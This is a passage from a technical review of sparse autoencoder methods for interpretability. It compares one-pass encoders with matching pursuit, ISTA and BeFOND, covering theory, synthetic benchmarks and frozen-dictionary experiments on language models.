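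Matching pursuit's advantage comes from differences in strength between active features. Suppose one feature is active at 10 and another, orthogonal to it, at 1. A third atom, absent from the input, overlaps with the strong feature by 0.15 and not at all with the weak one, so it scores 1.5. A tied TopK encoder with k = 2 would choose this absent atom over the weak feature, which scores only 1. Matching pursuit subtracts the strong feature first, which reduces the absent atom's score to zero, and then selects the weak feature. Vompa likewise cites a result by Wen, Zhang and Yu (2020) that orthogonal matching pursuit does well when the coefficients fall off quickly from largest to smallest.

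Tropp's condition is of little use as a guarantee for realistic cases. The synthetic benchmark SynthSAEBench has about 34 active features per input, so the condition would require a coherence below 1/67, or about 0.015. The average overlap between nearest neighbours in the benchmark is 0.15, ten times that limit, and at that overlap the condition would cover at most three active features.

A better dictionary couldn't fix this. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and by the Welch bound, a limit on how far apart directions can be, some pair among that many must overlap by at least 0.035. For a large dictionary to satisfy the condition with 34 active features, the space would need roughly 67², or about 4,500, dimensions. This requirement again grows with the square of k, so in the worst case this guarantee for greedy search scales no better than the one for linear readouts.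 The nonlinear bound's figure of 920 dimensions doesn't apply to it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With two active features it requires a coherence below one third, and both small examples violate it. In the example with e1, e2 and d3, the coherence is 0.6, and greedy selection picks the wrong atom first because the two true atoms together raise the absent atom's score above their own. With three atoms at 120 degrees, the coherence is 0.5, but greedy selection with the signed rule succeeds on every valid code because the true atoms lower the absent atom's score.

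Other results are more favorable to greedy methods. Joel Tropp and Anna Gilbert proved in *Signal Recovery from Random Measurements via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2007) that, with a random dictionary, a number of dimensions proportional to k log p is enough for orthogonal matching pursuit to recover any one fixed code with high probability. This is the greedy counterpart of Vompa's result, and it relies on the same doubtful assumption of random directions. Costa and colleagues point to work by Peotta and Vandergheynst (2007), in which matching pursuit works with a highly coherent dictionary as long as the large overlaps stay within small groups of atoms. This structure may be closer to how related features are arranged in a network, though nobody has shown that learned dictionaries have it.

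### From codes to dictionaries

None of these results gives the size of the gap in a real network. The gap depends on how many features are active, how strongly they are active, and whether overlapping features tend to occur together. Nobody can measure these directly without knowing the true features.

The proofs also don't cover how a method learns its dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues distinguish recovering a code when the dictionary is known, which restricted isometry makes possible, from recovering the dictionary itself. The second problem has no unique answer without further assumptions, because for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with the code M⁻¹z gives the same activation as D with z. Classical results show that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine one dictionary, but not that gradient descent will find it with either kind of encoder.

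A small amortization gap is not evidence of a good dictionary, because the gap only compares codes for a given D. If an SAE learned only m atoms, all orthogonal, a tied encoder could compute the best codes exactly and the gap would be zero, whatever features the network used. Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders push training towards atoms that may overlap less than the true features do.

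## Experiments on artificial data whose true features are known

With artificial data, experimenters can measure how large a one-pass encoder's errors are and test dictionary learning, which the theorems do not cover. They choose the feature directions and decide which features are active on each input and how strongly. They train each method only on the resulting activations, then compare the learned atoms and codes with the true ones.

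Four studies have compared one-pass and iterative methods in this way, at very different sizes.

| Study | True features | Dimensions | Active per input | Atoms learned | Training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 50 to 10,000 | fewer than features | mostly 10 | one per feature | mostly 5,000 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 (256 to 1,536 in one test) | about 34 | 4,096 | 200 million |
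| Vafaii and colleagues | 16,384 | 768 (256 to 1,536 in one test) | about 34 | 4,096 or 16,384 | about 200 million |

### Giving away less and less of the answer

O'Neill and colleagues separated inference from dictionary learning by varying how much of the ground truth they gave the methods. When they supplied the true codes, the methods only had to learn to predict a code from an activation. A standard SAE encoder reached an MCC of about 0.5, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached about 0.6. Both trained on the true codes, so the difference reflects what a single linear map with a cut-off can compute. The difference was slightly larger in a bigger version of the experiment with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

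Given the true dictionary instead, each method had to find codes that rebuilt the activations from it. The MLPs again beat the SAE encoder, this time by nearly 10%. The best codes came from per-input inference, which started from the SAE's output and improved it by gradient descent on the L1 objective.

When neither the true codes nor the true dictionary was supplied, as in a real network, per-input inference lost almost all of the advantage it had shown with the true dictionary. Using the SAE's dictionary, it reached about the same MCC as the SAE encoder. Classical sparse coding, which has no encoder and adjusts codes and dictionary together, scored more than 10% higher on the codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary. The MLPs learned better dictionaries than the SAE by a similar margin, but their codes were only slightly better.

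The differences between methods are more informative than the absolute scores. The strengths in this data come from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative, and a latent that ends in a ReLU cannot output negative values. A latent that reproduced the positive half of its feature perfectly and missed the rest would have a correlation of only about 0.73 with that feature.

The experiment also doesn't test greedy selection. O'Neill and colleagues note that matching pursuit might have done better than their gradient descent, and an exact solver for the L1 problem recovered both codes and dictionary better than their own sparse coding. Sparse coding's lead shrank when some features occurred far more often than others, and the MCC of all methods fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. This case is probably more realistic, since features in language models also differ in frequency.

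### Combinations that never occurred in training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested the methods on combinations of features that were missing from the training data. Feature 1 occurred only alongside features from the first half of the list in training, and only alongside features from the second half in the test. They measured the MCC of the codes and how well a simple classifier could predict from the codes whether feature 1 was stronger than 0.5.

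The smallest example has three features in two dimensions. The SAE's training inputs paired feature 2 with either feature 1 or feature 3, and its encoder had an extra layer of 256 units. It recovered the codes for these pairs almost perfectly. When features 1 and 3 occurred together, however, it encoded every such input using features that had occurred together in training, so the extra layer helped only with familiar pairs. A search doesn't have this weakness because, given a dictionary, it doesn't depend on which features usually occur together.

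At every size from 50 to 10,000 features, FISTA with the true dictionary had an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on unseen ones, and the classifier was right about 97% of the time. The information was therefore recoverable. SAEs mostly had an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5, even with plenty of dimensions, and more data did not help them. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 inputs, while a JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. In the same test, classical dictionary learning, which alternates between FISTA and updates to the dictionary, rose from about 0.5 with 100 inputs to 0.98 with 1,000.

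Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the SAEs' encoders or dictionaries were at fault by replacing the trained encoders with FISTA and keeping the dictionaries frozen. The MCC stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, close to what the encoders had achieved, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code instead of from zero led to the same result, because the L1 problem has no local minima that aren't global. Correcting the atoms' lengths didn't help because their directions were wrong. The researchers conclude that the dictionary, not the encoder, is the bottleneck.

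This conclusion is mostly right for the dictionaries they tested, but it is too strong as a general rule. The strength of the L1 penalty mattered. With 5,000 features and the best setting, FISTA on a frozen dictionary reached about 0.4, compared with 0.25 for the encoder. TopK was a larger exception. With 100 features, the atoms of a TopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA on those atoms started at an MCC of about 0.87 on unseen combinations. The TopK encoder had levelled off below 0.5 on a problem of the same size, and only about half of the latents it activated were correct, so the problem was the encoder rather than the dictionary. The paper is inconsistent about whether this lasts at larger sizes. According to the text, the TopK advantage vanished with 5,000 features, but a figure caption puts the cosine above 0.9 throughout.

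Classical dictionary learning also failed at scale, with its MCC falling to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues take this as evidence that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. But they kept the training set at 5,000 inputs with ten active features each, so each of the 10,000 features occurred only about five times. In their test with 100 features, the method scored about 0.5 when each feature occurred ten times and 0.98 when each occurred a hundred times. A shortage of examples could therefore explain most of the decline at scale. In the benchmark described next, even the rarest features occur about 100,000 times during training.

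Barin-Pacela and colleagues also trained an MP-SAE, but they discuss its results only together with those of the other SAEs, whose codes gave the classifier no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Their specific objection to the MP-SAE is theoretical. Suppose two active atoms overlap by ρ and have strengths a₁ and a₂, with a₁ the larger. Matching pursuit gives the first atom a coefficient of a₁ + ρa₂, which is too large, and then gives the second a₂(1 − ρ²), which is too small. FISTA avoids this imbalance because it keeps adjusting both coefficients.

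### A larger benchmark

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely. The most common of its 16,384 features occurs on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature occurs only when its general parent does. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features. An SAE this narrow has to leave most features without their own latent, and it may combine several features in one latent to reduce its error.

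Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE with between 15 and 45 active latents per input, using five random seeds for each setting. MP-SAEs reconstructed the activations best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed them poorly but had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88. The ranking stayed the same when they varied the correlations, the frequencies and the depth of the hierarchies. MP-SAEs also had the advantage of never having dead latents.

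For comparison, they trained logistic-regression probes, simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples, to detect the 4,096 most common features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, though this is not exactly comparable to the SAE's score, which averages over whichever features its latents matched. The result matters for the theorems because each probe computes one dot product and applies a cut-off, as a JumpReLU latent does. A one-pass encoder of the standard form could therefore have detected these features almost perfectly. The SAEs fell short mainly because training without labels did not find the right weights.

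### How a search can fit noise

In the most important test for matching pursuit, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256, with 25 active latents, which made the features overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, as expected for a harder problem. MP-SAEs explained more, but their MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs overfit superposition noise, using accidental overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction without finding the underlying features.

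A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. If a dictionary had 4,096 random atoms unrelated to the true features, the atom closest to a given activation would account for about 0.9% of the activation's squared length in 1,536 dimensions, about 1.7% in 768 and about 5% in 256. A smaller space is easier to cover, so even a meaningless dictionary gets better at rebuilding activations as the number of dimensions falls, which is also when the features become harder to tell apart. Matching pursuit repeats this choice 25 times, each time picking the atom that best matches what the earlier choices left over.

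A TopK encoder also selects from 4,096 atoms, but if it selects several because of the same accidental overlap, their contributions add up and overshoot. Every step of matching pursuit reduces the error, whether or not the chosen atom corresponds to a feature. Gradient descent then adjusts the atoms to improve such fits. The version of matching pursuit in this benchmark also had no rule for stopping early, so it used all its steps even when the residual contained only features that had no atom in the dictionary.

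### An encoder with a single correction

In March 2026, one of the benchmark's authors had Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, work on improving SAEs on SynthSAEBench with little human oversight. In about two days it raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the supervised probes, and the MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its ideas, taken from the 2010 LISTA paper, was to have the encoder compute a code as usual, apply the same matrix E to the residual, and correct the code using 0.3 times the result.

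This correction added only a few percentage points. The rest of the improvement came from changes to training that have little to do with inference, such as starting with more active latents and gradually reducing their number. A single correction worked best. With more than three, the variance explained went up while the latents tracked the true features less well. MP-SAEs show the same pattern, although this encoder does not select atoms greedily.

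Another team of Claude agents reached an F1 of 0.989 with a rule that applies only after training. For every active latent i, the rule computes

dᵢ·(x − Σ zⱼdⱼ), where the sum runs over all other active atoms j,

and switches the latent off if the result is below a threshold. The formula measures how much of atom i remains in the activation once the other atoms have accounted for their share. It can only remove latents, never add them, so a large part of the remaining error must have been false positives.

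An MCC of 0.84 is close to the limit, since even a decoder with 4,096 atoms trained on the *true* codes reached only about 0.87. That decoder scored no higher because an atom that minimises the error picks up parts of the features that have no atom of their own. However, the agents tuned everything to one artificial data set, so some of the gain may be specific to it. The LISTA-style encoder is still unproven on language models, where it seemed to break with a weight of 0.3 and its effect was hard to distinguish from noise with smaller weights.

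### BeFOND

BeFOND, which Vafaii and colleagues presented in October 2026, recovers features better than the SAEs and still recovers them well as overlap grows. Its codes record only whether a feature is present, so an atom's length is no longer fixed at one and instead represents the feature's typical strength.

BeFOND stores its estimate of the probability rᵢ that feature i is present as log-odds uᵢ. The estimate starts from a prior value uᵢ⁰, learned from how often the feature occurs. In each update, if the noise has a variance of one, uᵢ moves in proportion to

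dᵢ·(x − Σ rⱼdⱼ) − ½‖dᵢ‖² − β(uᵢ − uᵢ⁰), where the sum runs over all other atoms j.

The dot product is the same quantity as in the pruning rule above, with probabilities in place of coefficients. Because half the squared length of the atom is subtracted, the evidence favours a feature only if more than half of its atom is left to explain. The last part pulls the estimate towards the prior, with a strength set by the constant β, so a rare feature needs more evidence than a common one.

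Once inference is finished, BeFOND holds the probabilities fixed and improves the dictionary. It does not send gradients back through the inference steps, as the MP-SAE does. Its learning rule also corrects for frequency. Under ordinary gradient descent, an atom moves only on inputs where its feature is active, so in SynthSAEBench the most common feature would get 800 times as much training as the rarest. BeFOND's update is

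change in D ∝ (xrᵀ − DE) P⁻¹

averaged over a batch of inputs. The matrix E records how often features are active, alone and in pairs, according to the inferred probabilities, and P records the same according to the prior. The bracket is the ordinary gradient step, and P⁻¹ divides out the frequencies. Vafaii and colleagues proved that if P equals E, the errors in all atoms shrink at the same rate. In practice the two matrices match only approximately. The optimiser that most SAEs use, called Adam, corrects for part of the imbalance by itself. But for 16,384 features whose frequency falls with the square root of their rank, the slowest direction would still learn at least 11 times more slowly than the fastest, at least in a simplified analysis that assumes known codes.

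Vafaii and colleagues repeated the test with progressively fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, again using 4,096 atoms for 16,384 features. BeFOND had the highest MCC throughout, and its MCC fell only slightly as the overlap grew. It had no dead latents. When they removed the interactions between latents, so that each atom's activation no longer depended on what the others explained, recovery fell as the overlap increased. Putting back only the suppressive interactions restored much of the lost recovery. With only the reinforcing interactions, nearly the whole dictionary became active.

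They also trained dictionaries with 16,384 atoms, one for every true feature, and measured MCC, average F1, and F1 on the rarest quarter of the features. BeFOND scored highest on all three. The baselines trained for this comparison included MP-SAEs with a target of 35 active latents and a method that infers probabilities iteratively but learns its dictionary with Adam. The data differ slightly from the standard benchmark in that the strength of a specific feature no longer depends on that of its parent, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

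### What the overfitting depends on

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that simple linear encoders may be so hard to beat because more expressive encoders can easily overfit. BeFOND is a counterexample to the broad version of this claim, since its inference is far more expressive than a linear encoder and it still recovers features better. Its advantage grows with overlap.

A narrow dictionary can't be the whole cause either. BeFOND also had 4,096 atoms in the test where MP-SAEs overfitted, and giving the MP-SAE an atom for every feature did not bring it level with BeFOND. Narrowness probably makes the problem worse, because features without an atom leave some of their signal in the residual for a search to fit.

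The MP-SAE and the LISTA-style encoder both overfitted, the latter after more than three corrections, and both learn by gradient descent through every step of the inference. Training can therefore shape the dictionary to make the *search* reconstruct well. BeFOND and classical dictionary learning prevent this by holding the codes fixed while they update the atoms. Greedy selection might explain the overfitting in the MP-SAE, since matching pursuit never withdraws a choice, but not in the LISTA-style encoder, which updates all its latents together and can withdraw any of them.

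This makes the learning rule the most likely cause, though BeFOND differs from the MP-SAE in other ways that could explain the result. It penalizes activating a latent, and it cannot freely choose an atom's coefficient to reduce the error. Either restriction would make noise harder to fit. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping matching pursuit, stopping it when the next atom explains too little, and updating the dictionary with the codes held fixed. None of the four studies ran it. For now, the evidence for overfitting applies to MP-SAEs as people currently train them, not to search-based methods in general.

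### The limits of artificial data

All four studies assume that features are linear directions and that only a few are active at once. If a network represents some features in another way, these experiments can't show which method works better. The right settings for the artificial data are also unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose an overlap between features that would match about a billion features in a space of 2,000 dimensions, roughly the width of the small language model Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features that model has. Their benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models, including good reconstruction and poor probing scores for MP-SAEs. This is somewhat reassuring, but researchers already knew of these patterns, so the benchmark did not predict them.

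One setting looks unfavourable to matching pursuit. Greedy selection gains most when some active features are much stronger than others, for the reason given in the previous section, and most strengths in SynthSAEBench lie close to 4 or 5. But when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths vary far more, MP-SAEs still did not take the lead on MCC or F1. (Plain L1-trained SAEs unexpectedly had the best MCC in that case.)

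The random directions are a more serious limitation, because a trained network may arrange related features, such as "Christmas" and "December", systematically. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because a method that fails under these ideal conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is reasonable for methods that rely only on sparsity and linear directions, but weaker for the MP-SAE, which Costa and colleagues designed with hierarchies of features in mind. If real networks arrange the directions of general and specific features in a way that a step-by-step search can exploit, a benchmark with random directions would not show that advantage.

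## Replacing the encoder of an already trained autoencoder

Researchers can't compare a code with the true features of a real network, but they can still test inference separately from dictionary learning by replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a search over its frozen dictionary. This test is limited because the old encoder helped shape the dictionary's atoms. Suppose the encoder often activates latent j by mistake when feature i is present, and the two atoms overlap. The reconstruction then overshoots along atom i, and gradient descent reduces the error partly by turning atom j away from atom i. A better search would avoid the mistake but would still have to use the turned atom. So a search that does better than the encoder shows that the encoder was using the dictionary poorly, but the encoder may still be the cause of poor results when the search does no better, because it may have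 damaged the dictionary during training.

Freezing the dictionary also has an advantage, because an SAE's atoms are trained with an encoder that has to detect each of them with a single projection. A powerful search used during training might find directions that the network has no simple way to read.

### Gradient pursuit at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the swap in 2024, when most SAEs still used a ReLU and an L1 penalty. The search was gradient pursuit, the greedy method that approximately refits all its coefficients after each new atom. The team scored it by loss recovered, which measures how well the language model still predicts text when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x:

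loss recovered = 1 − (CE(x̂) − CE(x)) / (CE(0) − CE(x))

CE(v) is the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) when the vector v replaces the activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that raises the loss as much as a vector of zeros scores 0.

On a single-layer language model, gradient pursuit recovered clearly more of the loss than the SAE encoders did at the same L0, as one would expect from a stronger algorithm. In a control experiment with a random dictionary of the same size, it performed very poorly, so its success depended on what the SAE had learned and not only on having many directions to choose from.

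The team also found that a dictionary from an SAE with an L0 of 99 gave the best results even when gradient pursuit could use far fewer atoms. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* also reports that, for a code with 10 active atoms, the dictionary of an SAE trained at an L0 of about 100 worked better than the dictionary of one trained at an L0 of 10. Part of this may be an artefact, since ReLU SAEs tend to have many barely active latents that raise L0 without contributing much. But the finding fits the later work on SynthSAEBench, where starting training with more active latents and then reducing their number helped.

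The same paper used the swap to compare gated and ReLU SAEs. In a gated SAE, a threshold determines whether a latent fires, while a separate scale and bias determine how strongly. The L1 penalty applies only to the firing, so it no longer shrinks the coefficients. With their own encoders, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. When gradient pursuit replaced both encoders, the best gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best ReLU dictionary. The ReLU dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, and the gated one from an SAE with an L0 of 20 to 30. A ReLU SAE with a weak penalty can apparently learn a dictionary about as good as a gated SAE's, but its encoder can't produce equally sparse codes with that dictionary.

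Gradient pursuit still beat the gated SAE's own encoder, though by much less than it beat the ReLU encoder. Shrinkage explains only some of the difference. Freezing a ReLU SAE's directions and learning a new scale and bias for each latent removed the shrinkage, but the SAE remained well behind the gated one. A gated encoder whose two parts share weights is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder. The large gap on ReLU SAEs is therefore a poor guide to how much a search would improve a more recent SAE.

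*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* treats gradient pursuit as an upper bound on what an encoder could achieve with the same atoms. This is reasonable in practice but not strictly true, because a greedy search can miss the best set of atoms. The gap between the learned encoder's reconstruction and the best possible one could therefore be larger than the measured gap.

### Small coefficients or different atoms?

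One reader of DeepMind's early results suspected that the search mostly found the same code as the encoder and gained its advantage by adjusting small, uninterpretable coefficients. He proposed setting every activation below a small threshold to zero for both methods and checking whether the advantage disappeared.

The team replied that it had already compared gradient pursuit with two simpler corrections. One kept the encoder's k highest-scoring latents for each input and optimized only their coefficients. The other learned a scale and shift to undo the shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both. The first comparison is more informative because the coefficients were already fitted to the input, so gradient pursuit's remaining advantage had to come from choosing different latents.

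The team also expected the proposed threshold to make little difference, because gradient pursuit usually gives any atom it selects a substantial coefficient. SAE encoders produce many values just above zero, which interference would explain. For one SAE with an L0 of about 40, the team plotted the strength each method gave one latent. The two methods agreed closely where the latent was strongly active, but hardly at all where it was weakly active.

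This answers the objection about reconstruction, but it doesn't establish which method handled the weak activations correctly. The team inspected a few latents by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but it did not run a blind comparison. It also noticed that gradient pursuit almost always selects a new atom orthogonal to those already chosen, which seemed artificial. This happens because refitting removes nearly all of the residual's component along the chosen atoms. If two related features with similar directions are both present, the search may select only one of them.

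### Refining the encoder's code

In *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) blamed amortized inference for four common faults of SAEs: dead latents, dense latents (which fire on a large share of tokens), feature absorption, and feature splitting (where several latents share what should be one concept). They found that stronger sparsity usually made several of these faults worse at once, and they argued that a single encoder has to be a compromise between too many different inputs.

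The figures here come from a third-party digest, Papernotes' *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). At one late point in training, a standard SAE had 35% dead latents and an absorption rate of 0.92. During training, the average amortization gap shrank while the other faults got worse. By itself, this is weak evidence against amortization. Absorption reduces the number of active latents by using one atom where two would otherwise be needed, so pressure to use few atoms encourages it in any method, including one that runs a new search for every input.

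Replacing the encoder while keeping the decoder is a better test. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of computing codes with the same decoder, mainly on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The fully amortized version used the SAE's encoder, and the non-amortized version solved the L1 problem from scratch for each activation. The semi-amortized version started with the encoder's code and improved it with a few steps of ISTA, a non-greedy method that adjusts all coefficients together. During these steps, an inactive latent becomes active only if its atom's dot product with the residual is larger than the penalty λ. They adjusted λ to keep the number of active latents similar across the three versions, so that none would gain an advantage from a denser code.

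Papernotes gives these results, including those for LocA-SAE, the design that Sun and colleagues propose:

| Model and SAE | Inference | Error (NMSE) | Dead latents | Splitting (ΔF1) | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | Grouped encoders | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
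| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the activations, so lower is better. ΔF1 is the gain in F1 from classifying a concept with two latents instead of one. A large gain suggests that two latents share the concept. The absorption rate measures how often related latents fire in place of a concept's main latent.

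Refinement improves every number in the table, and Sun and colleagues conclude that amortization causes the faults. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. On the usual definition of NMSE, an SAE that always returned the average activation would score no more than 1. The TopK encoder on Pythia scored 1.5, which is worse than that constant output. A general limit of one-pass inference is unlikely to produce an error this large. It looks more like a fault in this SAE's training or evaluation, in which case almost any correction would have helped.

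The share of dead latents is also a doubtful measure when the inference method changes. A dead latent's atom remains in the dictionary, and a search can still select it, though the atom may not have improved since the latent died. The search could use it to reduce the error slightly, and the latent would then count as alive without representing any feature. Conversely, a latent that fired only because of interference would stop firing under better inference and count as dead.

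ΔF1 has a similar problem, since it falls to zero if two latents predict a concept no better than one, even when both predict it badly. Absorption on Gemma also went from nearly universal to nonexistent while the dictionary stayed the same, which is odd. Suppose the atom for a specific feature has fully absorbed a general one, so that it points along the sum of the two directions. On an input with both features, this atom alone explains the activation and leaves no residual to activate the general latent, whether the search is greedy or not. Refinement can restore the general latent only if the specific atom leaves part of the general feature's direction unexplained. So either the encoder had been suppressing latents that the dictionary could still support, or the measure responds strongly to something other than absorption.

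Vafaii and colleagues, who reviewed the same experiments, describe more mixed results. Extra ISTA steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK SAEs but hardly changed how well their latents predicted known concepts. Solving the L1 problem from scratch made splitting worse for a TopK SAE on Gemma and increased dead latents for standard SAEs on Pythia. But both kinds of per-input inference made targeted probes more selective on Pythia-160M and generally raised the scores for interventions on the model's generated text.

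These intervention results are the best evidence for the refined codes. Both methods share a decoder, so any difference must come from which latents the code activates and how strongly, and the score depends on how the model responds. But the results come from one small model, and ISTA is not greedy, so they are weak evidence of how matching pursuit would perform with the same atoms.

### LocA-SAE

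Running a search on every token is expensive, so Sun and colleagues also proposed LocA-SAE (for "Local Amortized SAE"), which reduces the compromises of a shared encoder without any iteration. It starts from a trained SAE and computes an angular variance for each latent j:

AVarⱼ = 1 − ‖μⱼ‖

The vector μⱼ is the average of all activations on which latent j fires, each scaled to length one. When these activations all point the same way, μⱼ has length one and the angular variance is zero; as their directions spread out, μⱼ gets shorter and the variance approaches one. According to Papernotes, the method sorts the latents by angular variance into eight groups and gives each group its own encoder and its own quota of active latents, for example 6, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1. All groups share the decoder, and training continues from the weights of the original SAE.

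Sun and colleagues interpret high angular variance as a sign that a latent responds to several unrelated things. This is only a rough guide. A latent for a very general feature, such as "this text is in French", fires on tokens that otherwise have little in common, so it can have high variance without being ambiguous.

The separate encoders may also matter less than they appear to. Each latent in an ordinary SAE already has its own row of encoder weights, so stacking eight encoders that each compute only their own latents gives an ordinary encoder matrix. The difference is that latents compete for selection within their group rather than across the whole dictionary. The limits of a TopK encoder still apply, because no latent accounts for what the others have explained.

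On Pythia, LocA-SAE had no dead latents and less splitting and absorption than the refined TopK codes, but its error was much larger. On Gemma it again had no dead latents, but Vafaii and colleagues note that its latents predicted concepts less well than a standard SAE's on the probes.

### Why a better reconstruction can come from a worse code

Variance explained and loss recovered depend only on the reconstruction x̂, so two different codes that produce the same x̂ get the same scores. This is true of loss recovered because the language model's later layers receive only x̂. These metrics can show that a reconstruction preserved the information the model uses, but not that the active latents correspond to features the model represented.

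A greedy search can improve the reconstruction while making the code worse. Suppose the true features have directions e1 = (1, 0, 0), e2 = (0, 1, 0) and d = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the SAE learned atoms for e1 and d but not e2. For the activation x = 2e1 + e2, the scores of the two atoms are 2 and 0.6. A tied encoder with a threshold of 0.7 returns the code (2, 0), which is correct for both features that have atoms and captures 80% of the squared length of x. Two steps of matching pursuit select e1 and then d, because d overlaps with the remaining e2. The resulting code, (2, 0.6), captures 87% but includes feature d, which is absent from x.

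The extra 7 percentage points come entirely from the false positive. Orthogonal matching pursuit and an exact search for the best two atoms would both give the same code, because the error comes from the missing atom, not from greedy selection. A stopping rule that rejected scores below 0.7 would prevent the error here but would also miss weak occurrences of d.

Dictionaries may often lack atoms for true features. On artificial data, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. If a dictionary for a real model were similarly incomplete, a search could often rebuild missing features from the wrong atoms. In the frozen-dictionary tests, also on artificial data, better inference left most codes about as far from the true codes as before.

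Varying the number of ISTA steps gives some evidence of the same effect on real activations. For a BatchTopK SAE, Papernotes reports an NMSE of 0.477 after 5 steps and 0.046 after 50. The absorption rate was 0.110 after 5 steps and 0.121 after 50, and there were no dead latents in either case. The error fell by about 90%, but neither of the other two measures improved. Those measures are imperfect, but they would probably have shown some improvement if the additional steps had mainly corrected false or missing features.

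### When to start from the encoder's code

Starting the search from the encoder's code (a warm start) saves time because the encoder has already found most of the strongly active latents. As in the tests on artificial data, a warm start does not improve the result of a full L1 search, so the benefit comes from stopping the search early. Each ISTA step takes about as much compute as another encoder pass.

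Fujita tested such a hybrid on images in *Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (2026). A LISTA-style encoder makes the first estimate, and a few ISTA-style steps correct it. The hybrid did better than the encoder alone and was much faster than long searches. This result only indirectly supports refining an SAE's codes, because Fujita trained each method separately, so the hybrid could adapt its dictionary to its own inference. The dictionaries were also not necessarily larger than the input space, so there may have been less of the interference that makes one-pass encoders fail.

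Staying close to the encoder's code also helps keep the latents' labels accurate. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the texts on which the encoder activates it. DeepMind's comparison showed that a search changes when a latent fires, especially at low strengths, so its old label may no longer fit. A few corrective steps affect the labels less than a new search does, but anyone who relies on weak activations would still have to recheck the labels.

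Greedy search is less suitable for this kind of correction. If matching pursuit starts from the encoder's code, it can add atoms the encoder missed, but under the signed rule it cannot lower the coefficient of an atom the encoder activated by mistake. ISTA can do both. Gradient pursuit falls between matching pursuit and ISTA because it can lower coefficients when it refits them.

A warm start makes most sense when there is independent evidence that the dictionary has the right atoms and the encoder mainly confuses overlapping ones. A few steps, perhaps five to twenty-five judging by Sun and colleagues' results, can then remove false positives and add missed latents with a moderate amount of compute. For a large collection of text, one could run the encoder on every input and refine the codes only where an important latent is close to its threshold or the residual is large. But if the dictionary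 lacks the atom for a feature, more steps will only find better substitutes for it.

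## Training greedy and iterative decompositions on real models

If a frozen dictionary lacks the right atoms, researchers can train a new one together with the search that will use it, as they have done on image and language models. MP-SAEs, the greedy version, usually reconstruct activations better than one-pass SAEs, but in the one detailed test on a language model, their latents matched known concepts less well. The best results on known concepts come from BeFOND, a non-greedy method that takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE.

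### How an MP-SAE learns its dictionary

An MP-SAE has no encoder matrix, so training mainly changes its dictionary. For each activation x, it runs T steps of matching pursuit. If d₁ to d_T are the atoms it selects, in that order, and each has length one, the final residual is

r_T = (I − d_T d_Tᵀ) ⋯ (I − d₂d₂ᵀ)(I − d₁d₁ᵀ) x.

Here I is the identity matrix, and each bracket removes the part of the current residual that lies along one atom. The loss is the squared length of r_T, averaged over activations. Gradient descent adjusts the selected atoms to reduce this loss.

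The selection step provides no gradient, because a tiny change to an atom almost never changes which atom the search selects. Training therefore updates an atom only on inputs for which the search already selects it.

The first atom, d₁, also affects every later step, because each one works on the remainder left by the steps before it. Training can reduce the loss by turning d₁ towards a direction that occurs in the data. It can also reduce the loss by turning d₁ so that the later atoms reconstruct the remainder well, even if d₁ then points away from any feature. This second effect may be why MP-SAEs overfit on artificial data.

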